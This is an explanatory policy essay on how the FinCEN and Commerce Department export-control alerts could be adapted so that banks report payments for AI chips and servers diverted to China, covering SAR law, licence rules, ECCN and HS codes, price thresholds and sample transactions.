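# The FinCEN and Commerce Department export-control alerts as a model for reporting diverted AI chips

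## What the alerts are and who acts on them

The FinCEN and BIS export-control alerts are a short series of public documents in which two US agencies tell banks how to recognise and report payments for goods exported in breach of US export controls. The series started in June 2022 with goods for Russia's war in Ukraine. In November 2023 the agencies extended it to the rest of the world and added AI chips to the goods to watch. Manufacturers, shippers and customs officers normally handle export controls. The alerts involve banks because smugglers have to pay for the goods, and those payments leave their own records.

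### The two agencies

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects reports from banks and other financial firms, analyses them and passes its findings to investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive munitions may leave the country, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). FinCEN does not make export decisions.

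BIS also has its own agents. The third document in the series, FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023, "the 2023 global notice"), describes BIS as the only federal law enforcement body that works exclusively on export controls. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose administrative penalties for unintentional violations, which in 2023 could reach $353,534 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

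FinCEN has information about payments that BIS lacks. In its press release for the 2023 global notice, FinCEN said that BIS uses banks' reports to investigate violations. Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, expected the new reports to lead to more investigations and add more names to BIS's blacklist of foreign buyers. Cases involving advanced technology, including semiconductors, went to the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS and the Justice Department had set up in February 2023. It had teams in twelve American cities, each with BIS export agents, FBI agents, Homeland Security investigators and a federal prosecutor, so a bank's report on a suspicious payment could, at least in principle, reach people who could make an arrest.

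### What banks report, and what an alert adds

The report is a suspicious activity report, or SAR. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) and its regulations require banks, casinos, insurers, securities brokers and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, to file SARs. Chip makers, server distributors and freight forwarders have no such duty.

*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), requires a bank to file a report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 falls under one of several grounds. The broadest ground covers a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and for which the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has not yet identified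 a suspect. The parallel rule for money transmitters and similar businesses, *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, has a threshold of $2,000 and allows no extension.

AI servers cost far more than either threshold, so the thresholds hardly matter for chip smuggling, but they do affect how many other reports are filed alongside those on chips. The lawmakers Hill and Davidson put the number of SARs in 2025 at about 4.8 million and asked FinCEN for higher thresholds, according to a summary of their letter by the law firm Orrick (2026). MLex reported that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, has told lawmakers that Treasury is discussing the matter at its highest levels. However, a related rule proposal left the thresholds unchanged.

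Nobody at a bank may disclose a SAR or reveal that it exists, and a bank that receives a subpoena for one must refuse and tell FinCEN. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN and the banking regulators restated in September 2026 that this secrecy does not cover the underlying facts, and confirmed that a bank may ask a customer what a transaction is for. This is an obvious question for a two-month-old trading company that has just bought several million dollars' worth of servers. The law also protects the bank from liability to anyone for filing a SAR.

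An alert adds no new duty to these existing obligations; FinCEN only "requests" and "urges." FinCEN says on its page *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* that its advisories usually contain typologies (accounts of how a kind of scheme normally works), red flags (observable features of a customer or payment that raise suspicion without proving anything) and guidance on complying with its rules. Banks can build these into the systems that monitor customers' payments.

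Whether a bank has "reason to suspect" a payment depends heavily on what the person reviewing it already knows. A compliance officer who has never heard of server smuggling has little reason to suspect a trading company that pays a hardware distributor, and an alert gives the officer that reason. It probably also makes it harder for the bank to plead ignorance later, since FinCEN and its delegates examine whether banks file the reports they should. The alert also gives filers a key term, a fixed phrase to write in the SAR, so that analysts can find every report on that subject among the millions filed.

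### Licences, lists and diversion

Most goods leave the United States without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on its technical specifications, its destination, who will use it and for what. BIS lists the technical specifications in the Commerce Control List, which it links to a chart of countries. The EAR can require a licence for an export (a shipment out of the United States), a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer (a change of user or use inside one foreign country).

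The Entity List, the blacklist that Axelrod had in mind, names foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence, even when the same goods could go to another firm in the same country without one. A listed company has trouble buying in its own name, so the natural workaround is to buy through someone who is not on the list.

Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. A transshipment point is a third country that the goods pass through on the way. These countries handle a lot of legitimate trade, which makes them useful as cover. Suppose a firm in Malaysia orders AI servers, declares that they will run in its own data centre, and then forwards them to a buyer in China. The papers for the original sale may look normal. The violation happens when the firm reexports the servers, and the bank that handled the purchase may have seen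 only a Malaysian company paying a hardware supplier.

### The chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. Manufacturers usually mount the chips on boards and install several in a server, a computer made for a data centre, so smugglers often move whole servers rather than loose chips.

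The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and products that contain them, since October 2022. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restates BIS's reason, which is that the chips could enable military intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises BIS's further finding that China is diverting chips to those ends as part of its military modernisation. In their 2023 global notice, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to look out for advanced technologies that could support mass surveillance as well as those with military uses.

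### Four documents

FinCEN and BIS issued the 2022 alert on 28 June, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was their first joint alert of this kind, according to the law firm Steptoe's *New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions*. The alert asked financial institutions to watch for attempts to evade the new export controls on Russia and Belarus, and gave them the key term FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. The chip controls did not yet exist, so the alert was not an early attempt to address chip diversion.

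The supplemental alert followed on 19 May 2023, for the same readers and under the same key term. The press release, FinCEN's *Supplemental Alert*, lists the additions: the export restrictions of the intervening year, descriptions of evasion schemes, further red flags, and nine "high priority" Harmonized System codes. The agencies used these codes, the customs numbers that traders worldwide use to classify goods, to tell banks fairly precisely which goods Russia wanted most.

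The agencies issued the global notice on 6 November 2023. FinCEN classes it as a notice and the two earlier documents as alerts, but the difference seems to be only in the label, since the notice's own filing instructions refer to it as "this alert". Banks were again the main audience, though FinCEN said exporters could use the red flags too. The agencies extended their request to cover evasion on behalf of any hostile state or illicit actor, and created a second key term, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for everything unconnected with Russia. They also listed the "disruptive" technologies that deserved scrutiny. The list includes logic and AI chips under advanced semiconductors and GPUs under supercomputer hardware, along with quantum technologies, hypersonics, military bioscience and advanced aerospace. This time the agencies gave no customs codes.

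BIS published the 2025 chip guidance for industry on 13 May 2025, without FinCEN. It is the only one of the four devoted to AI chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes two parts, new red flags about counterparties and a set of due diligence steps that BIS urges exporters to take.

### The position in December 2026

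Banks have a notice that mentions AI chips in passing, while exporters have guidance that covers them in detail. FinCEN does not appear to have issued banks an alert on AI chips since. Its list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, includes none specific to chips or computing power. Both export-control terms are still on the list, and FinCEN has not marked either as rescinded, though it has marked several others that way. Its later alerts cover other subjects. FinCEN (2026) issued one in September on overseas scam centres. In October it published an alert on the A7 Network, a Russia-linked operation that helps Iran evade sanctions, according to Newsroom America. At the end of that month it issued an alert on certain cross-border payments through money services businesses and a notice on the abuse of charities, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New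 Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026).

FinCEN often creates key terms for narrow subjects, so it would be hard to argue that AI chips are too narrow for one. The July list has separate terms for cheque fraud through stolen mail, human trafficking around the 2026 football World Cup, fraud against student aid and fraud with deepfake media.

A newer BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restricts exports to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts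 of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's summary makes data centres, chip foundries and exporters responsible for checking customers, and does not mention banks. BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury, which houses FinCEN, had directed and written the rule, but bank reporting on diversion still rests on a notice from 2023.

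There is a decent case against a dedicated alert for AI chips. Banks must already report suspicious payments, the 2023 global notice already names AI chips and GPUs, and a usable key term already exists. Another alert would also add to banks' work when, according to Morrison Foerster, regulators are trying to reduce it. But the red flags in the global notice would fit nearly any controlled item, and a SAR about AI servers for China carries the same key term as one about aircraft parts for Iran. The more specific information on how chip smugglers behave is in a document for exporters, who see orders and shipping papers that a bank often does not.

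A useful alert for AI chips would have to describe accelerators and servers in words that appear in payment records, list signs of diversion that a bank can see from an account, and let FinCEN and BIS find the resulting reports quickly. Since November 2026, its drafters would also have to decide how to handle remote access. The payment that signals it may be a monthly fee from a Chinese company to a data centre in a third country, which a bank would struggle to distinguish from any other cloud computing bill.

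## The legal basis: what a bank can be asked to report

FinCEN cannot ask banks to report whatever the government happens to find worrying. A SAR needs a ground in the regulations, and FinCEN and BIS set out four in their joint alerts. They cover a transaction that:

- involves money from illegal activity, or an attempt to disguise such money;
- aims to evade the reporting and record-keeping rules of the BSA itself;
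- has no apparent lawful purpose; or
- uses the bank to facilitate a crime.

The agencies treat export-control evasion as using the bank to facilitate a crime, because the other grounds for reporting fit it badly. Someone who buys smuggled AI servers usually pays with legitimate money, such as a company's revenue or its investors' capital, and that money becomes the proceeds of crime only when it reaches the smuggler. Evading the BSA's rules means, for example, splitting a cash deposit into small amounts so that the bank does not have to report it, and few people buy servers with cash. The lack of an apparent lawful purpose fits better when a new shell company buys $5 million of hardware, since it may well have no visible reason to do so, but a computer trader has an obvious reason to buy computers.

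Treasury's SAR rule for banks does not mention facilitating crime, although its rules for money transmitters, casinos and securities brokers do. Banks have the equivalent duty under separate SAR rules from their own regulators, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. This makes little difference to what banks report, but an alert on chips should cite both sets of rules.

Only wilful export violations are crimes, so if an exporter merely misreads the rules, its bank is not, on a strict reading, facilitating a crime. In practice, a bank can rarely tell a mistake from a wilful violation from the payment alone, and it is not required to make that distinction.

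A bank needs only a suspicion to file a report. As Steptoe noted of the 2022 alert, the transaction need not violate the EAR. Suppose a customer that told its bank it imports furniture pays $3 million to a server distributor and then pays a freight forwarder in Hong Kong. The bank does not know which chips are in the servers, whether they needed a licence or whether anyone obtained one. It can still file, and the report would be proper even if the servers turned out to contain nothing controlled. However, the facts must be ones that could point to a particular offence, and the list of offences for AI chips has changed several times since 2022.

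### What is unlawful for AI chips in December 2026

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS judged each chip by how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower data links for the Chinese market.

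BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and dropped the data-link test. The rule kept the licence requirement for all of China and added products and countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The requirement also no longer depended on the delivery address alone. An exporter now needed a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

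FinCEN and BIS had issued their 2023 global notice eleven days earlier. The only notice in which banks are asked to look out for AI chips therefore predates the headquarters test, on which much of the current regime depends.

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for buyers and destinations that BIS considered safe. It did this through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also added controls on the weights (the learned numerical settings) of some AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

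The announcement left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that test from its old place in the EAR into the new worldwide requirement, which BIS had now dropped. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) describes this uncertainty in the trade. BIS settled the question more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, when it said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied to all destinations outside the United States. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore had therefore needed a licence throughout, while a Singaporean-owned firm there had not.

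Meanwhile BIS had made some sales to China easier. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, BIS reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 accelerator, its equivalents and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is BIS's measure of computing power: the trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200's TPP is roughly 15,800. The exporter must also certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also lists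 customer checks and safeguards on remote access as conditions.

The exporter still needs a licence for every such sale. The easier treatment applies only to chips shipped from the United States (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). A licensed H200 can go from California to Shanghai, but BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipping the same chip there from Singapore.

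The rule of 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and to data centres that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If a data centre starts serving such customers after buying its chips, it needs a licence itself. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, and gave existing providers 90 days (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence.

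BIS has also made smaller changes. It suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended (BIS, 2025). In July 2026 it announced looser export controls for the United Arab Emirates.

### Why Russia was easier

By the time of the 2023 supplemental alert, exporters needed a licence to send Russia almost any kind of technology and many ordinary industrial goods. BIS refused most applications, and a coalition of 39 states had similar controls. A compliance officer who learned that a shipment of electronics had ended up in Russia therefore had strong grounds for suspicion from the destination alone, and a bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo had much the same reason for concern as one in New York.

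China buys a great deal of electronics lawfully, so an officer can infer very little from the destination alone. To judge whether a payment for AI servers involves a violation, the officer would have to know which chips are inside, which country they are being exported from, who ultimately owns the buyer, whether the exporter has a licence and, if the buyer is a data centre, who rents it. A payment record seldom contains any of this. Exporters with specialist lawyers spent a year unsure whether the headquarters test applied, so it seems unreasonable to expect a payment reviewer to have known.

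Chip controls also have less support in other countries' laws. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule keeps this claim worldwide. But a company that forwards servers from a third country to China may break no local law, so its local bank has no local offence to suspect. In the November rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The United States did not need such threats to get Germany or Japan to restrict exports to Russia.

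The changing boundary is a smaller problem than this might suggest, though. Shipping the best AI chips to China without a licence has been unlawful since October 2022, and supplying them without one to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has been unlawful since November 2023. Most of the changes have concerned which licences BIS grants, which third countries need them and how the rules treat rented computing. A smuggler who invents a customer in Kuala Lumpur is concealing something under every version of the rules. A lawful sale of H200s to China now also comes with a licence and a laboratory report, which an unsure officer can ask for. Banks also normally find out who owns a corporate customer when it opens an account, so they may spot a Chinese parent company that a chip distributor would miss.

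A sensible alert would therefore put the settled prohibitions in its main text and the rest in a dated annex on a web page that BIS keeps up to date. FinCEN and BIS took almost eleven months to supplement their 2022 alert. At that pace a chip alert would have gone out of date several times in 2026 alone. An annex for December 2026 might look like this:

| Transaction in the most advanced AI chips | BIS licence | Since |
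|---|---|---|
| Export from the United States to China | Required. Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, presumed refusal for stronger ones | October 2022 (easier review since January 2026) |
| Shipment to China from a third country | Required. Presumed refusal | October 2022 |
| Sale outside the United States to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China | Required | November 2023 |
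| Sale to other companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Required, except for US-headquartered groups if the exporter reports the sale | November 2026 |
| Delivery to a foreign data centre that will supply over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Required, except for commercial recommender systems | November 2026 |
| Purchase and use inside the United States | Not required | |

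The table leaves out several licence exceptions, but a bank does not need them to form a suspicion. The drafters would also have to translate BIS's vocabulary into common terms. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", so a bank employee who searched invoices for "SI semiconductors" would find very few matches.

### A shipment, a rental and a domestic purchase

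Suppose the Malaysian firm that secretly plans to forward its servers to China pays for H200 servers by wiring money to an American distributor's bank in Texas. Until 18 November 2026, the sale to Malaysia generally needed no licence. If the distributor knew nothing of the plan, the Texas bank would have had to suspect a violation that had not happened yet, in a country where the bank had no customer.

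The export to Malaysia now needs a licence of its own, so the bank can ask the distributor for it when the payment arrives. If the distributor has no licence and cannot explain why it does not need one, the bank has good reason to suspect that the account is being used for a crime. It should report, even though a licence exception or a clerical error may turn out to explain the missing licence. The joint alerts were written for this situation, and the legal basis for a report is as strong here as it was for Russia. The November rule has arguably made it stronger, because the required paperwork must now exist earlier.

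Renting is much harder to judge. Suppose a Chinese AI company pays a data centre in Thailand every month to use its accelerators. Before 19 November this was not an export violation. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A bank that reported the monthly fee as export-control evasion in 2024 would have been reporting lawful business, unless the chips had reached the data centre illegally.

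The same fee may now point to a violation, but only if the data centre uses controlled chips and supplies more than 12 million TPP to customers of the restricted kind, for work other than a commercial recommender system. Even then, a provider that was already above the threshold before the rule came out has until February to get its licence. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable.

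A bank could at least use the size of the bill. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H200s running around the clock would cost about $1.1 million a month. A $20,000 fee is very unlikely to reach the threshold on its own, but a bank should ask about a $5 million fee. However, a customer that splits its work among unconnected data centres may stay below the threshold at each of them. The payment might also never pass through a US bank, in which case nobody has to report it to FinCEN. The November rule gives banks an offence to suspect, which they lacked before, but an ordinary cloud bill is weak evidence of it, so they would need another sign, such as an intermediary that hides who the customer is.

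In the last case, the chips never leave the country. An unknown company in Delaware raises money from private investors, buys 1,000 servers from an American distributor, installs them in a warehouse in Ohio and trains a powerful AI model without telling anyone. People worried about dangerous AI development might want the authorities to hear about this buyer more than about any smuggler. But nothing has been exported or transferred abroad, and the headquarters test in the May 2026 guidance covers only destinations outside the United States. Even the American subsidiary of a Chinese company could apparently buy the servers and use them in Ohio without a BIS licence.

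The bank could still report on the ground that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, for example if the company described itself as a bakery when it opened its account. This ground no longer applies once the bank has a reasonable explanation, so a developer can remove it by truthfully saying that it is training an AI model and does not want its competitors to know. Voluntary reporting does not help either, because Treasury's rule lets a bank file on a transaction outside the mandatory grounds only if it believes the transaction is relevant to a possible violation of a law or regulation.

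A cautious bank might file regardless, since the law protects it from liability and an unnecessary SAR costs it little. If many banks did so, FinCEN would mostly collect the names of companies that had bought a lot of computers, with no crime to investigate. A few of the buyers would turn out to be exporting the servers or spending stolen money, but those cases are already reportable whether or not the buyer is secretive about AI.

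### What an alert on covert AI development would need

FinCEN can use an alert to direct banks' attention to an existing offence, but it cannot create a new one. An alert about covert AI development itself would first need a law that made the secrecy illegal. Such a law could require buyers to declare large purchases of accelerators, or developers to declare large training runs. Congress would probably have to make deliberate concealment a crime, because if the only penalty were a civil fine, banks could report a suspected breach but would not clearly be required to.

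The United States had begun to write such a rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs to the Commerce Department, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to collect the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the regulation. If the regulation had taken effect, a bank that found an undeclared server cluster in the United States might have had reason to suspect a violation.

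Treasury has a narrower tool that needs no new offence. It can order businesses in a named area to report certain payments for a limited time, and since 2016 it has done this to identify the people behind shell companies that buy expensive homes without a mortgage. A similar order to server distributors would produce a list of large buyers. Anyone who split up purchases to stay off the list would be evading a BSA rule, and banks must report such evasion. The BSA's purposes mostly concern crime, tax and national security, and it is uncertain whether they would cover an order about lawful computer purchases.

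## Naming the goods: from weapons components to accelerators and servers

An alert has to name the smuggled goods for banks, and the name is useful only if it appears in their files. Between June 2022 and November 2023, FinCEN and BIS tried identifying the goods by export-control number, then by customs code, then in plain words.

### The three lists for banks

In the 2022 alert, the agencies listed goods in a table with their ECCNs. An ECCN starts with a digit for the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security) and a letter for the type of item (A for equipment, D for software). The table included aircraft parts (9A991), cameras (6A993), vacuum pumps (2B999) and integrated circuits (3A001, 3A991 and 5A991). The agencies labeled oil field equipment EAR99, which covers goods that fall under the EAR but have no ECCN.

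An exporter works out the ECCN and reports it to the US government in its export filing, which the bank does not receive. Most banks could therefore use only the everyday names in the table, and a word like "cameras" covers a wide range of products.

The agencies switched to HS codes in the 2023 supplemental alert. They took the nine codes mainly from parts recovered from Russian weapons in Ukraine:

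| HS code | Goods |
|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips |
| 8542.33 | Amplifier chips |
| 8542.39 | Other integrated circuits |
| 8517.62 | Machines that receive, convert and send data, including network switches and routers |
| 8526.91 | Radio navigation equipment |
| 8532.21 | Tantalum capacitors |
| 8532.24 | Multilayer ceramic capacitors |
| 8548.00 | Electrical parts of machinery not listed elsewhere |

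Traders need an HS code to clear customs almost anywhere, so the code appears on customs declarations, usually on commercial invoices, and often on packing lists and certificates of origin. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and countries add their own digits at the end (the United States uses ten in all). A bank may see these papers if it finances the shipment, but normally doesn't if it only transfers the money.

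The nine codes cover a great deal of legitimate trade, but this mattered little for exports to Russia because nearly every chip sent there needed a licence anyway. BIS had written some of its Russian controls directly in customs codes, so a shipment's code could be enough to show that it was restricted.

BIS expanded the list to 38 codes in July 2023 and later added seven more, some of them for bearings used in heavy vehicles. By February 2024, its *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), developed with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, had 50 codes. The original nine make up the top two tiers. BIS reserved Tier 1 for goods that are critical to precision-guided weapons, that Russia does not make and that few companies in the world produce. The lower tiers range from diodes to machine tools. The British government describes the list as "living" in its own version, *Russia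 Sanctions*, which it updated in August 2024.

In the 2023 global notice, FinCEN and BIS dropped codes and described "disruptive" technologies in words, including AI chips and GPUs. They told banks to review any commodity descriptions they had. They also flagged open-account payments if the goods named in the payment memo matched the list or the Commerce Control List, or if the money moved through a known transshipment point. A person can read this list without training, but it works poorly as a set of search terms. A seller of AI servers is likely to write "rackmount server" on the invoice rather than "supercomputer computing hardware", and a shop that sells gaming cards will write "GPU" on every receipt.

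### How export controls classify AI hardware

The ECCN for advanced chips is 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives its thresholds as of February 2025. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part, if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92.

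Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It catches small chips that a buyer could combine to replace a large one. Nvidia's H200 has more than three times the TPP of the first threshold. Weaker data-centre chips fall under 3A090.b, and the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need falls under 3A090.c. BIS exempts processors below 4,800 TPP if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, so a chip's classification can depend on how it is marketed.

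Computers and circuit boards that contain such chips fall under 4A090, unless another ECCN already covers them. Another ECCN often covers servers because they include encryption, which has its own ECCNs. BIS addressed this overlap in its October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) by adding a ".z" paragraph to nine existing ECCNs. Its 2025 chip guidance gives servers under 5A992.z as an example. An ordinary office server with standard encryption is typically classified under 5A992.c, so its code may differ from a restricted server's only in the last letter.

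The ECCN is precise, but only someone with the technical data can assign it, so a bank clerk with only an invoice cannot do so independently. BIS does not always trust even the chip's manufacturer to classify it. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are 3A090.a and meant for data centres. The customer's word is not enough to overcome this presumption, but performance figures from a designer that BIS has approved can be, for example, as can proof in some cases that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options further.

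### The same hardware at customs

Customs officers classify goods mostly by form and function, so a bare processor belongs under tariff code 8542.31 whether it will train an AI model or control a dishwasher. For boards and servers, the best official guide is a tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, put a 25% duty on a narrow group of chips. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) then told importers, in *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, to look for the affected articles under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30.

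CBP did not assign each type of hardware to a code, but the wording of the codes suggests the following:

| Hardware | ECCN | Likely HS code | Other goods under that HS code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare accelerator chip | 3A090 | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, laptops and appliances |
| Accelerator board | 4A090 or a .z entry | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Computer cases, motherboards, ordinary graphics cards |
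| Complete server | 4A090 or a .z entry such as 5A992.z | 8471.50 | Web, email and office servers |

Of these four codes, all but 8473.30 are on the Common High Priority List, and BIS names 3A090 among the ECCNs that the list covers. A bank that screens trade documents for Russia therefore already has most of the codes it would need for AI hardware. But if it applied the same screen to Malaysia, it would stop a large part of the country's electronics trade. Headings 8471 and 8473 also include consumer electronics, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

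The tariff is a good test of whether customs codes can pick out an accelerator, because the government had to do exactly that in order to collect the money. The six digits were not enough. CBP added two performance windows:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second; or
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

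The law firm White & Case infers in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the windows describe Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The White House fact sheet named the two products, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

Importers now have to add a special code, 9903.79.01, to goods that fall within either window and owe the duty. An alert that used this code would direct banks to the wrong shipments. As White & Case explains, the duty applies in practice to chips that enter the United States for testing before a licensed sale to China, so the code mostly marks lawful shipments. It also appears only on American import papers, so a smuggler's invoice from Kuala Lumpur would not have it.

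Worse, everything outside the two windows goes under another code, 9903.79.02. Nvidia's B200, which is more powerful than the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so it shares this code with the office server.

### What else an alert could name

The obvious alternative is to list product names. A reader who sees "8 x H200" on an invoice needs no knowledge of TPP, and software can search for the term. But server makers sell these machines under their own model numbers, and you can't tell from the name that Dell's PowerEdge XE9680 holds eight accelerators. Nvidia also releases new chips about once a year, and searches for short names such as "B200" are bound to match unrelated products such as pumps or printers. The list would therefore need to include the main server makers' model numbers, and BIS would have to update it every few months. Smugglers would read the list too and could relabel their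 invoices, though a false description would be evidence of intent if investigators later inspected the goods.

Price per unit is probably the most useful addition. An ordinary server might cost $10,000 and one with eight H200s about $300,000. Both figures are round assumptions, since sellers negotiate the prices of large AI systems privately. FinCEN and Commerce could use an alert to ask banks to look at goods under 8471.50 that cost more than, say, $100,000 each. That threshold would exclude nearly all office servers but still include some mainframes and large database machines.

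A price floor would miss older accelerators. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold, but a used one sells for far less than a new H200. In the 2023 global notice, the agencies also told banks to watch for customers who pay significantly more than known market prices. That advice is sensible for capacitors, but compliance officers have no public price list for accelerators, so an alert would have to supply dated price ranges.

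Supplier names are useful because every wire transfer includes the payee's name. Few companies design advanced accelerators, and not many more build servers around them. However, the large server makers also sell laptops and storage, so a payment to one of them is weak evidence of an accelerator purchase. Payments to smaller resellers are more informative, but these companies open and close quickly, and naming lawful businesses in a public alert would almost certainly harm them. FinCEN could share their names with banks privately.

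Many banks record an industry code for each business customer when it opens an account. In the North American system, 423430 stands for computer wholesalers and 518210 for data centres and web hosts. A bank could use the codes to spot a restaurant buying AI servers, but not a smuggler that registers as a computer wholesaler, which may accurately describe its business. The bank also knows the code only for its own customer, not for the company at the other end of the payment.

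A data centre also needs network switches, power equipment, cooling and a great deal of electricity. In the 2025 chip guidance, BIS treats it as a red flag if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers it orders. A bank could look for the corresponding payments to electricity suppliers, landlords and contractors. Their absence would be suspicious in a company that says it will run the servers itself. However, an established data centre may have paid for its equipment years ago, a tenant may pay a single monthly fee for everything, and an honest reseller would have no such payments. Purchases of this equipment are also poor search terms by themselves. Network switches, for example, come under 8517.62, one of the original nine codes, but ordinary offices buy them too.

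None of these identifiers would be enough on its own. A reasonable alert entry would combine a short description ("servers or circuit boards containing AI accelerators"), the four HS codes and a price floor for each form of hardware. The dated annex would list current model names. Banks could then ignore an HS code unless the price or the description also matched.

### One order in two sets of records

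Suppose the Malaysian company that plans to forward its servers to China orders 64 of them from the American distributor, each with eight H200s. At the assumed price, the order costs $19.2 million.

In one version of the deal, the company pays by letter of credit, which is a promise by the buyer's bank to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, here a commercial invoice and a packing list. The distributor's bank in Texas handles the documents. In the other version, the company wires a 30% deposit and the rest before shipment, so the Texas bank sees only two incoming payments.

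| Detail | Letter of credit with invoice and packing list | Bare wire transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | Names and addresses | Names, account numbers and usually addresses |
| Description of goods | "Rackmount server", often with model and accelerator | None, unless someone wrote it in the memo |
| HS code | Usually 8471.50 | None |
| ECCN or licence number | Sometimes | None |
| Quantity and unit price | 64 at $300,000 | None |
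| Amount | $19.2 million | $5.76 million, then $13.44 million |
| Packages and weight | 64 crates of about 170 kg, 11 tonnes in all | None |
| Delivery | Consignee and address in Malaysia | None |
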